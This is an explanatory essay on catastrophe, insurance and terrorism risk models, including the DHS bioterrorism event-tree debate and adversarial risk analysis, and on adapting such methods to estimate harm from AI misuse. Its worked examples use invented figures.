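# Terrorism, Catastrophe and Insurance Risk Models and Their Use for AI

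## What a catastrophe risk model calculates

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and calculates the loss each would cause to a given set of people or property. Insurers use these models to price cover against hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorist attacks, and to decide how much reinsurance (insurance on their own losses) to buy. Governments use related methods to compare the risk of terrorism in different cities. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to adapt both sets of methods to artificial intelligence, mainly to estimate the harm from people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

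They did so because the usual tests of AI systems leave out most of what an estimate of harm needs. Developers typically score a new model on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks, and take extra precautions if it scores high on a dangerous task. The score shows that the model can do the task, but it doesn't measure how many people will try to misuse the model, how many will succeed, or how much damage each success will do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that benchmark results work best as signs that a capability exists, and poorly as measures of how likely or serious its use would be.

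Developers can measure the frequency of some kinds of misbehavior directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates they later saw in use, though the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000 replies forecast, 35.2 observed). This method works only for behavior that is common enough to count, and the study set its threshold for detecting new misbehavior at about 3 in 100,000. A catastrophe might need only one user among many millions, and Williams and colleagues leave such rare cases to stress tests. The study also counted bad replies without measuring whether they led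 to harm.

Insurers of natural disasters have long had a similar shortage of events to count. *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, a brochure from the large modeling company Verisk, explains that past losses are a poor guide because there are few of them and because the buildings, their values and the cost of repairs have since changed. Insurers therefore turned to estimating losses from simulated events. AI developers have a regulatory reason to study how they did this. Jackson and colleagues point out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to model risk with "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

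### Risk, hazard and capability

Much of this work starts from a definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, whose examples came largely from nuclear power. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

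R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick thought the common phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a likely small loss with an unlikely enormous one when their products match. They preferred to rank the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst scenario down. The resulting curve shows the chance that damage will reach or exceed any given amount.

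Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick added a category for everything the analyst has not thought of. They proposed to estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Years without such an event are some evidence that these events are rare, but they don't show how bad one would be.

Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as a source of danger, whereas risk also includes the likelihood that the danger turns into actual loss. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) classes the capabilities of AI models as hazards. It argues that a capability score is one input to a risk model. The model's output must be in units of harm and likelihood.

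To assess deliberate attacks, analysts also need to distinguish capability, intent and vulnerability. DHS's *Risk Lexicon* (2010), the official vocabulary of the US Department of Homeland Security, defines an adversary's capability as the ability to attack by a particular method. A threat requires both capability and intent. Vulnerability is whatever leaves the target open to damage from an attack. Knowing that an AI model could help to write a cyberattack on a power grid therefore helps analysts estimate capability, but not whether anyone wants to attack the grid or how well its operators have defended it.

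The usual way to put these parts together is a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Definition of Risk*, from the US disaster response agency FEMA, describes the formula as widely used. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis and three co-authors, defines the terms most clearly. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack causes damage if it takes place. Consequence is the average amount of damage from an attack that causes any. Suppose a stadium has a 1% chance of being bombed in a given year, a bombing has a 30% chance of causing deaths, and bombings that cause deaths kill 200 people on average. The risk is 0.01 × 0.3 × 200, or 0.6 expected deaths a year.

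Splitting the risk up this way shows officials which part of it each kind of spending reduces. Intelligence work lowers the first number, barriers and guards the second, and emergency medicine the third. But the product has the fault that Kaplan and Garrick complained of. A street market with a 30% yearly chance of attack, a 50% chance that the attack causes deaths and four deaths on average also comes to 0.6, and few mayors would plan for the two places in the same way. RAND acknowledges that an average can misrepresent the risk of extreme events, but uses one partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of the extremes depend so heavily on assumptions when there is little historical data.

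### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model keeps the full list of scenarios and calculates a loss for each. The following example shows the steps for one simulated hurricane and one house, using invented figures for the house.

The model starts with a catalog of simulated events, often tens of thousands of them, each with a location, a strength and a yearly rate. For a hurricane, it calculates the local intensity, which is the wind speed or depth of water at every affected address. In this example, the wind at the house reaches 130 miles an hour. The model then uses the exposure data, which are the insurer's record of what stands at each address. Here they show a timber-framed home that would cost $400,000 to rebuild. An equation called a damage function estimates the damage from the wind speed and the type of building. Engineers derive these functions from laboratory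 tests, surveys of wrecked buildings and old insurance claims. If the function gives 30% for this house, the damage is $120,000. Two identical houses in the same wind rarely suffer identical damage, so a model may use a range of outcomes instead of a single percentage.

The model applies the policy terms last. If the deductible, the part of the loss that the owner bears, is $20,000, the insurer owes the remaining $100,000, or less if the policy's limit is below that amount. The model adds up what the insurer owes on every policy in the storm's path to get the insured loss for that storm, then moves on to the next event in the catalog.

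*NatPar* (2026), a paper on modeling natural catastrophes, groups these steps into four blocks: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms. ("Vulnerability" here means the damage a building takes at a given intensity, which is close to the security meaning but not identical.) Modelers keep the blocks separate so that they can update and check each one against its own data. The separation also makes the method easier to apply to other risks. Terrorism models replace storms with attacks, and models of AI misuse, such as the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also break the path from a hazard to a harm into steps and assign a number to each.

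A model run produces a long table of events, each with a yearly rate and a loss. Two summaries of this table matter most. The average annual loss is each event's rate multiplied by its loss, summed over all events. The exceedance probability curve gives, for each size of loss, the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. People often quote this chance as a return period, which is one divided by the chance. Karen Clark founded the first catastrophe modeling company, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987. In Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022), she put the return period of a $40 billion insured loss from American hurricanes at 10 years, and that of a $150 billion loss at about 100 years.

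Insurers were slow to use such curves. Until the early 1990s, most estimated their worst losses by rules of thumb based on the premiums they collected. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida on August 24, 1992, AIR ran the storm through its model and faxed its clients, mostly reinsurers in London, an estimate of $13 billion the same day. The costliest hurricane for insurers until then was Hugo in 1989, at $4 billion. Clark recalled in Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022) that one client bet her five pounds that Andrew would stay under $6 billion, and that AIR itself was "not 100% confident" in its estimate. The insured loss came to $15.5 billion, according to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Kunreuther, 1998), and at least 11 insurers failed. New reinsurers in Bermuda adopted the models, and the rest of the industry followed.

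Andrew was a good test of part of the method. AIR already knew that the storm had arrived, so its success supports the model's wind speeds, property values and damage functions, but it is almost no evidence about the yearly rates, which a single storm cannot confirm. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that two modeling firms estimate losses of about $100 billion if the same storm followed the same track today, while a third estimates $70 billion. These estimates all assume that the storm happens, so the firms disagree about the damage it would cause, apart from any disagreement about how often such storms occur.

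### An example with three events

Suppose a catalog holds only three events. At rates this low, an event's yearly rate is almost equal to its chance of happening in a year, so the table uses one number for both. The table also leaves out the small chance of two events in one year.

| Loss from the event | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Yearly chance of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
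| $1 billion | 0.02 | $20 million | 0.025 | 40 years |
| $10 billion | 0.004 | $40 million | 0.005 | 200 years |
| $100 billion | 0.001 | $100 million | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The third column adds up to an average annual loss of $160 million. The fourth column is the exceedance probability curve, and each entry is the sum of the rates in its own row and all the rows below. For example, a loss of $10 billion or more has a yearly chance of 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005, so its return period is 200 years.

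Some AI researchers already use this arithmetic. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows the compound Poisson process from the cyber insurance literature. In this model, harmful events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If events arrive at a rate of 0.025 a year and cost $6.4 billion on average, as in the example, the average annual loss is again $160 million. A constant rate is a strong assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

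If the rate of the rarest event doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the average annual loss rises by more than 60%, to $260 million. The 1-in-200-year loss stays at $10 billion, because the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is still only 0.2%, below the 0.5% that a 200-year return period represents. An insurer that looked only at the 1-in-200-year loss would see no change. That loss would rise only once the rate of the rarest event reached 0.005, when it would jump tenfold to $100 billion. At a rate of 0.002, it would stay at $10 billion even if the rarest event cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion.

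The average does reflect the change, but it doesn't show what an insurer would pay in a given year. An insurer with these three events would pay nothing in 39 years out of 40, and it would not pay anything close to $160 million in any of the other years. Most of the average comes from an event that the insurer will probably never see. Insurance Journal attributes the insolvencies of 1992 to companies setting their prices by the average loss while the largest possible loss grew.

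Return periods mislead by suggesting that losses occur at regular intervals. A 200-year loss can happen next year, and the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 14%.

Modelers also report the average loss beyond a chosen point on the curve, which Verisk lists among its standard outputs. Over the worst 0.5% of years, that average is $28 billion in the original example and $46 billion after the rate of the $100 billion event is doubled, so it reflects a change that the 1-in-200-year loss does not. But it also depends more on the rate of the rarest event, which has the least evidence behind it. Rates of 0.001 and 0.002 would be hard to distinguish using a century of records, because a hundred years without the $100 billion event would be about 90% likely at the lower rate and about 82% likely at the higher one.

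For this reason Kaplan and Garrick argued that one curve is not enough, and that an analyst who is unsure of the rates should show a family of curves and state a degree of confidence in each. If the evidence makes rates of 0.001 and 0.002 equally believable, the example has two curves, with averages of $160 million and $260 million. An analyst can combine these into a single average of $210 million, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the rate behind it was uncertain by a factor of two.

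## Whether an attacker's decisions can be given fixed probabilities

A sea wall does not change the chance that a hurricane will strike a town, so a catastrophe model can use the same storm rates whichever defenses an analyst tests. Terrorists, however, may respond to defenses by choosing a different target. Risk analysts disagree about whether they can still assign probabilities to an attacker's choices in advance, as they do for storms. They debated this question in unusual detail over the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which DHS completed in 2006.

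A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, which built a model covering 28 biological agents (pathogens and toxins that attackers might release). At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reviewed the model. According to the committee, officials had wanted the agents grouped by risk so that they could find gaps in the country's defenses and move money to them. The assessment is secret, and the public knows it mainly through the committee's 2008 review and DHS's objections to it.

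### Seventeen steps from a plan to an attack

The model was an event tree, a diagram of successive steps in which every branch has a probability and every path ends in a consequence. Nuclear engineers use such trees to work out how a chain of equipment failures could end in an accident, and DHS cited their work as the basis for its model. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's review, lists the tree's 17 steps. Some are choices by the attackers, and others are chances for the authorities to detect an attack or stop it before anyone carries it out.

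| Phase | Attackers' choices | Chances for the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1. Whether and how often to start an attack; 2. target; 3. agent; 4. means of release | |
| Acquisition | 5. Source of the agent; 7. country of production | 6. Interdiction |
| Production | 8–11. Four choices about making and preparing the agent | 12. Interdiction |
| Transport | 13. Storage and transport | 14. Interdiction |
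| Attack | 16. One attack or several | 15. Interdiction |
| Response | | 17. Detection |

In briefing slides that DHS (2008) attached to its objections, the first step has four branches: international organizations, state-sponsored groups, domestic organizations, and individuals or small groups. Each branch leads to eight types of target, and each type of target leads to 28 agents, which makes 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 branches by the third step. All 17 steps allow about a billion paths, though many end early because the authorities catch the attackers or the attackers fail to make the agent.

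The computer multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the path's overall probability. The National Research Council reports that, once attackers have chosen an agent, a typical path might have a probability of about one in 10 billion and end in tens of thousands of deaths or more. At that probability, a path with 50,000 deaths adds 0.000005 to the expected death toll. An agent's risk is the sum of such contributions from a great many paths.

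### Where the probabilities came from

Most of the numbers came from experts, most of whom worked for Battelle, because there have been too few bioterrorist attacks to calculate them from. The team used international records and intelligence to estimate how often each type of group would begin an attack, and it estimated the choice of target by comparing targets in pairs.

For the choice of agent, the DHS slides give a formula with two ingredients. Intelligence analysts ranked the agents roughly, mainly by "familiarity", and Battelle scored each agent on its lethality, its stability and how easily attackers could acquire it. The team combined the two like this, then scaled the results so that they added up to 1:

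selection probability ∝ (analysts' judgment)^0.6 × (agent's characteristics)^0.4

Doubling the analysts' score for an agent raises its weight by about 52%, and doubling Battelle's score raises it by about 32%.

Alan Washburn, an emeritus professor of operations research who examined the model for the committee, doubted that the experts knew what they were estimating. In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, Washburn (2008) explains that the team asked them for an "input regarding known preferences of terrorists", which each expert could read differently. If an expert had already allowed for an agent's lethality, the formula would count it again. This matters because the selection probabilities strongly influenced the ranking. According to the National Research Council, the three agents that the experts thought most likely accounted for about 80% of the total.

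Experts gave a range for each probability as well as a best estimate. The computer drew 500 versions of the tree from these ranges and calculated the expected deaths from each agent in every version. DHS then showed the average for each agent, with the 5th and 95th percentiles. It divided all the results by the total risk of the 28 agents, so that the averages added up to 1. An official could tell from the chart that one agent accounted for, say, a fifth of the risk, but not how many deaths that was.

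### Choices treated as chance

The committee recommended that officials not base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. This was a sharp change from its 2006 interim report, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had since received the full assessment. DHS (2008) objected that, according to its security records, copies had gone to the committee's chair and another member before the interim report came out.

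The National Research Council committee objected mainly to how the tree represents attackers. It assigns a probability to a terrorist's choice of agent in the same way as it would to a valve failure in a reactor. The committee argued that analysts should instead derive the probability of each choice from the attacker's goals and what the attacker can see of the defenses.

A second objection follows from the first. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had believed, the model would raise its estimate of the death toll from an attack with that agent, but not the chance that terrorists would choose it. That chance also would not fall if the government bought a vaccine.

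An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 0.1 a year. Agent A would kill 1,000 people and agent B 800. Experts think attackers would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts A's death toll to 200.

| Assumption about the attacker | Expected deaths a year before the vaccine | Expected deaths a year after it | Reduction |
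|---|---|---|---|
| Always a 60/40 split | 0.1 × (0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 800) = 92 | 0.1 × (0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 800) = 44 | 48 |
| Picks the deadlier agent | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.1 × 800 = 80 | 20 |

The vaccine looks more than twice as valuable if the attacker ignores it. Intermediate cases depend only on *s*, the chance that an attacker still chooses A after the government buys the vaccine. Expected deaths are 0.1 × (200*s* + 800(1 − *s*)), or 80 − 60*s*.

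The assumption can also change which defense looks best. Suppose the same money could pay for hospital care that cuts deaths from each agent by 40%. With a fixed 60/40 split, hospital care would leave about 55 expected deaths a year and the vaccine 44, so the vaccine is the better purchase. Against an attacker who picks whichever agent is deadlier, hospital care would leave 60 and the vaccine 80, so hospital care is better.

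Five members of the committee made their case to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), using an analogy to September 11. They wrote that experts using the department's method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing planes, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument seems weaker than the one about defenses, because any single plot is improbable in advance and an event tree adds up the risk over all of them. If the total had been too low, it would have been because the experts underestimated the chance of a large attack, and a model of the attacker's reasoning could contain the same mistake.

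### Whether experts can do the attacker's thinking

DHS replied that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and likely decisions when they gave their probabilities. Committee member Stephen Pollock had said at a 2007 meeting that this was entirely possible. The selection formula includes lethality, which gives the department's reply some support. A later chapter of the National Research Council's review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, therefore went too far in stating that the probabilities were independent of the consequences.

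But the formula has no term for defenses. When the team tested ways to reduce the risk, it varied the numbers for interdiction and medical treatment. In the example, this would lower A's death toll but leave the 60/40 split unchanged, which is the error the committee meant.

The department had a better argument against the committee's proposed replacements, which included decision trees and game theory. DHS understood these methods to assume that an attacker knows which option will kill the most people. In the example, the attacker would have to know that A would kill 1,000 people and B 800. Government modelers might be unable to establish that difference themselves, because a biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and their models could not always predict the result. Terrorists act on the consequences they expect, and DHS doubted that anyone could collect good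 evidence of those expectations.

However, an attacker needs much less knowledge to notice that the government has bought millions of doses of a vaccine, and the committee was mostly concerned with defenses on this scale. It also acknowledged that its approach would give a conservative estimate of the risk. In the example, 80 − 60*s* is at most 80, so a planner can use 80 as an upper limit without believing that attackers are so well informed.

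Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended event trees more generally. Steven Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. Barry Ezell and co-author Detlof von Winterfeldt had explained how to apply this view in a note that DHS commissioned in 2008. They advised analysts to estimate the probabilities from present defenses and what they know of terrorists' aims, and to estimate them again whenever the defenses change.

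This answers the claim that an event tree cannot represent an adversary. If experts in the example thought that only 20% of attackers would still choose A after the vaccine purchase, they could put 0.2 into the tree and get 68 expected deaths. But they would have to revise the probabilities again for every defense that officials want to compare, in a tree with 896 branches by its third step. The tree also doesn't help them decide whether the new figure should be 0.2 or 0.5.

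DHS also had Ezell and von Winterfeldt poll seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that event trees and related methods were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to keep these methods and add others. The poll is good evidence that the committee's rejection of the approach was not a consensus view, but it provides little evidence about the 2006 assessment because the analysts may not have known that assessment.

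### What the attacker may learn

Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox answered Ezell's group in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). The paper describes an attacker who has read the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker read it. DHS could reply that its rankings were secret.

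The second example works even if the defender keeps everything secret. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the toll of one attack to 100,000, or the toll of each to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, the defender might expect the attacker to choose it, and so spend the whole budget on reducing its toll. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker will then turn to A.

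Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, so it is the better plan even though B was the best guess.

An event tree could have given the same answer if someone had entered a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A. The example supports Ezell's group on what an event tree can represent, and Brown and Cox on how its probabilities should be derived. An expert who knew only the two chances of success would have no reason to choose 60% and 40%, because those figures depend on what the attacker can find out. They change if the attacker can also investigate A, or can investigate neither target.

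If the defender doesn't know which of these is true, Brown and Cox recommend the plan whose worst result is least bad. By their figures, splitting the budget results in at most 144,000 expected deaths in any of the three cases, while defending only against B results in up to 342,000.

### Complexity and errors

The committee also thought the model much more complicated than it needed to be, and most clearly criticized its use of ranges for the probabilities. Suppose experts think the chance that an attacker chooses A is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Every calculation of the overall odds then gives the same result as if the experts had said 0.6, the average. The National Research Council proved this for a single branching point. Washburn showed that it holds for the whole tree, because the computer drew the probabilities at different points independently. He advised DHS to drop the ranges.

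DHS accepted the mathematics but kept the ranges, because officials needed to know whether one agent's risk was distinguishable from another's. The department was right to keep them, and Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of curves for the same reason. But the ranges on the department's charts were incomplete, as Washburn pointed out. They showed the experts' uncertainty about the probabilities but not the chance variation in how an attack turns out, which is greatest for contagious diseases.

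The plainest mistake concerned repeated attacks. The model assumed that attackers who succeed once will keep trying until an attempt fails. If each further attempt succeeds with probability λ, the expected number of successes, counting the first, is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

For λ = 0.9 this is 10. The formula printed in the assessment gives 1.25, and the one DHS later supplied gives 91. DHS said the first was a typing error and its calculations had used the second. The second formula was also wrong. At the assessment's values of λ, about 0.56 and 0.64, it overstated the number of attacks by factors of about 1.7 and 2.1.

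DHS argued that this could not affect the ranking, because dividing by the total risk cancels an error that is the same for every agent. But the smaller factor applied to production abroad and the larger one to production in the United States, so the error would cancel exactly only if the split between the two locations were the same for every agent. At worst, the error could have shifted one agent's risk relative to another's by about a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

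The committee's criticism of the disease modeling was partly mistaken. It faulted DHS for using an epidemic model that needed more data than anyone had. DHS answered that the committee had examined a version planned for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used this type of model for only the six contagious agents. The complaint therefore doesn't apply to the other 22 agents. For the six, DHS said it had drawn its figures for infectious agents from more than 2,800 articles, but a large literature can still lack the particular numbers that a detailed model needs.

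### Ranking agents and choosing defenses

The committee's last major objection was that the assessment did little to help officials choose what to buy. If cheap detectors and better quarantine cut the deaths from every agent to a third, the committee suggested, no number on DHS's chart would change, because DHS reported only shares of the total. DHS replied that the White House and its own leaders had asked for relative risk, and that no longer dividing by the total was a "push of a button" change. Shares may be enough for an official dividing a fixed budget among agents, provided they reflect how much each defense would achieve. But they can't show whether the total budget is too large or too small.

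Ranking the agents one at a time also understates the value of defenses that work against several of them. Washburn noted that most contagious diseases ranked low individually, so a measure effective against all of them would look less attractive on the charts than it was.

DHS had run a simpler scoring method alongside the event tree, and reported that it confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking of the agents did not depend on the details of the tree. It doesn't help with choosing defenses, and DHS acknowledged in its 2007 presentation to the committee that the tools did not fully connect spending to reductions in risk.

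### The 2008 assessment

In its next assessment, in 2008, DHS corrected the formula for repeated attacks and asked intelligence analysts directly how many successive attacks to expect. It added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It still reported relative risk, using a revised calculation that Pollock had helped develop. Because some terrorists might choose the agent before the target, DHS also planned to ask experts about the two in both orders and combine the answers.

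DHS kept the event tree. It agreed that it should consider alternatives in the long term, but said that its budget, schedule and the presidential directives required the existing approach for 2008. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would alter the committee's view of the method. This was fair on the main question, because analysts still supplied the attackers' choices as inputs. DHS said it had budgeted for work on decision models in the 2009 fiscal year.

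## Modeling an attacker whose goals are uncertain

The critics of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment wanted analysts to derive an attacker's choices from the attacker's goals, but those goals are uncertain too. Assuming that attackers want to do as much damage as possible leads to a decision tree. Assuming that each side knows what the other wants leads to an equilibrium game, and assuming that the defender has only a rough idea of what the attacker wants leads to adversarial risk analysis.

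An invented example with two targets shows how the methods differ. An attack on target 1 succeeds 30% of the time, or 10% if the defender protects it. An attack on target 2 succeeds 20% of the time. The defender loses 100 from a successful attack on target 1 and 50 from one on target 2. The defender can protect only target 1, and the attacker can see whether it is protected.

### An attacker who does the most damage

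*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposed a "defender-attacker-defender" model of bioterrorism. The defender invests in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance affects whether the attackers bungle the attack, whether the authorities detect it, and how many victims there are.

An analyst solves this kind of tree backwards, from the last decision to the first. In a forerunner of the model that the National Research Council described in 2008, the attacker always chooses the branch with the highest expected damage. In the example, the expected damage is 0.3 × 100 = 30 at target 1 and 0.2 × 50 = 10 at target 2, so the attacker chooses target 1. If the defender protects target 1, the expected damage is 10 at both targets, so the defender's expected loss per attack falls from 30 to 10.

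The defender needs to know the odds of each chance event and the damage each attack would do. The solution gives the best investment, the attack to expect after it and the remaining loss. Nobody has to estimate the probability that the attacker will choose a given target. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009) quotes the three authors as writing that such estimates "will not increase our security". They would still use ordinary risk analysis to assess attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks. Their demonstration used made-up data, so it illustrates the calculation but isn't evidence that real terrorists behave this way.

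In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the National Research Council's review, Brown, Carlyle and Wood turned the same sequence into an optimization problem that a computer can solve for many combinations of defenses. In their small example, each of three attacks does 10 units of damage if the government buys nothing. With a budget of 3, the best purchase lowers the damage to 6, 8 and 7 units, respectively, and makes two emergency responses possible. One response reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by one unit each, and the other reduces the damage from the second alone by two. Dividing the effort equally between the responses leaves 6.5 units of damage from either the second or the third attack, and no other use of the budget has a better worst case. In this simplified model, the defender must divide the effort before seeing which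 attack has happened. A defender who could see the attack first would reduce the worst case to 6.

As in the vaccine example, assuming the most damaging attack gives an upper limit on the expected loss. But it can also make a useful defense look worthless, as a change to the two-target example will show.

### What each side must know in a game

A game-theoretic model can give the attacker goals that are not simply the reverse of the defender's. Suppose the attacker assigns a value of 1.5 to success at target 1 and 1 to success at target 2. If target 1 is unprotected, attacking it is worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 to the attacker, and attacking target 2 is worth 0.2, so the attacker chooses target 1. Protecting target 1 reduces its worth to 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the attacker switches to target 2. If the attacker instead valued success at target 1 at 2.4, attacking it would be worth 0.24 even with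 protection, and the attacker would still choose it.

The solution to the game is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side makes the best choice for itself given the other's choice. Some games have no equilibrium unless the players choose partly at random, and others have several, with no clear way to tell which one the players will reach.

To find the equilibrium in the example, the defender must know the attacker's values and estimates of success. If the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, the attacker needs the same information about the defender, and each side must know that the other has it, which game theorists call common knowledge. In a version John Harsanyi published in 1967, the attacker can be one of several "types" with different goals, but both sides must still agree on how likely each type is.

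*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2012) considers this unrealistic because terrorists and governments try to hide their beliefs from each other. The objection is strongest when neither side can see what the other has chosen. An attacker who can see the defenses, as in the example, doesn't need to know what the defender wants.

### Drawing the attacker's goals at random

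Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combined statistical risk analysis with game theory, and Banks, Rios and Insua (2015) expanded the approach into a book. The method takes the side of one player, usually the defender. The defender needs to know their own goals, the likely outcome of each attack against each defense, and how uncertain they are about the attacker. The calculation has four steps:

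1. Put probability distributions on what the attacker wants and believes.
2. Draw one set of values and beliefs from these distributions, and find the attack that would be best for an attacker who had them. Do this for each possible defense.
3. Repeat the draw thousands of times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its forecast probability against that defense.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate the expected loss under each defense, and choose the defense with the best result.

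In the two-target example, suppose the defender thinks the attacker values target 2 at 1 and target 1 at anywhere from 0.5 to 3, with every value in that range equally likely. If target 1 is unprotected, the attacker prefers it when 0.3 times its value exceeds 0.2, so when its value is above 0.67. This is true for (3 − 0.67) / 2.5, or 93%, of the possible values. If the defender protects target 1, the attacker prefers it only when 0.1 times its value exceeds 0.2, so when its value is above 2. This is true for (3 − 2) / 2.5, or 40%, of the possible values.

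Expected loss without protection: 0.933 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.067 × 0.2 × 50 ≈ 28.7

Expected loss with protection: 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 = 10

The forecast that 60% of attacks would go to target 2 does not affect the second figure, because an attack on either target then has an expected cost of 10. In this case the defender gains little from modeling the attacker's goals, since the simpler assumption that the attacker seeks maximum damage gave a similar answer (30 falling to 10).

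The forecast matters much more if the defender loses 150 instead of 50 from a successful attack on target 2. Without protection, an attack on either target then causes an expected loss of 30.

| Assumption about the attacker | Expected loss without protection | Expected loss with protection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses target 1 93% of the time, protected or not | 30 | 11.3 | 18.7 |
| Values target 1 at between 0.5 and 3 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
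| Chooses the attack with the highest expected damage | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If protection cost the equivalent of 5 per attack, a defender who made either of the first two assumptions would buy it, but one who planned for maximum damage would not. At a cost of 10, only a defender who used fixed probabilities would buy it. Parnell and his co-authors warned that fixed probabilities can understate risk, as they do here. But a defender who assumes maximum damage leaves out the benefit of protection against the 40% of attackers who would still choose target 1 and usually fail.

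A Harsanyi-style game would give the same middle row if both sides agreed that the attacker's value for target 1 was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 3. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, prove that the two methods give the same result whenever the attacker moves second and can see the defense. Unlike a Harsanyi-style game, adversarial risk analysis lets the defender use private beliefs about the attacker without assuming that the attacker knows or shares them. When both sides move at once, the two methods can recommend different defenses.

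### When the attacker has to guess the defense

An attacker who can't see the defenses has to predict them. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors, and burglars usually use the front, so the guard should watch the front. Burglars who expect this will use the back door. A guard who expects that will watch the back, and the burglars should then return to the front.

Level-k reasoning numbers the steps in this sequence. A level-0 player follows a habit without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Game theory avoids the endless sequence by looking for an equilibrium, in which the burglars and the guard would each choose a door at random. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender continues for as many levels as the available information supports, then uses a deliberately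 vague distribution for the next level, such as one that makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Rios and Rios Insua demonstrate this with an invented decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all American flights. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces sophisticated terrorists who try to predict its decision. Simulating their prediction requires a number for their guess at the government's estimate of the chance of a hijacking. The government has no information about that guess, so the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 at random. It also draws what these terrorists think the government wants, and works out how often they would expect marshals. It then draws the terrorists' own goals and finds their best choice. In 10,000 simulations, they attempted a hijacking 84% of the time.

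The other 20% of the probability goes to less sophisticated terrorists. The government has no idea how they would analyze its decision but believes they expect marshals about three times in four. They attempted a hijacking in 39% of simulations. The weighted average probability of an attempt, across all types of terrorist, is 75%, which makes marshals clearly the better choice, with an expected utility of 74.0 against 45.9 without them.

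Given the government's utilities, though, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%. The chance is higher than that for both groups, so the decision would be the same whichever group the government faced. An analyst who calculated such a threshold first would know how accurate the forecast has to be, and could sometimes leave out a few levels of reasoning.

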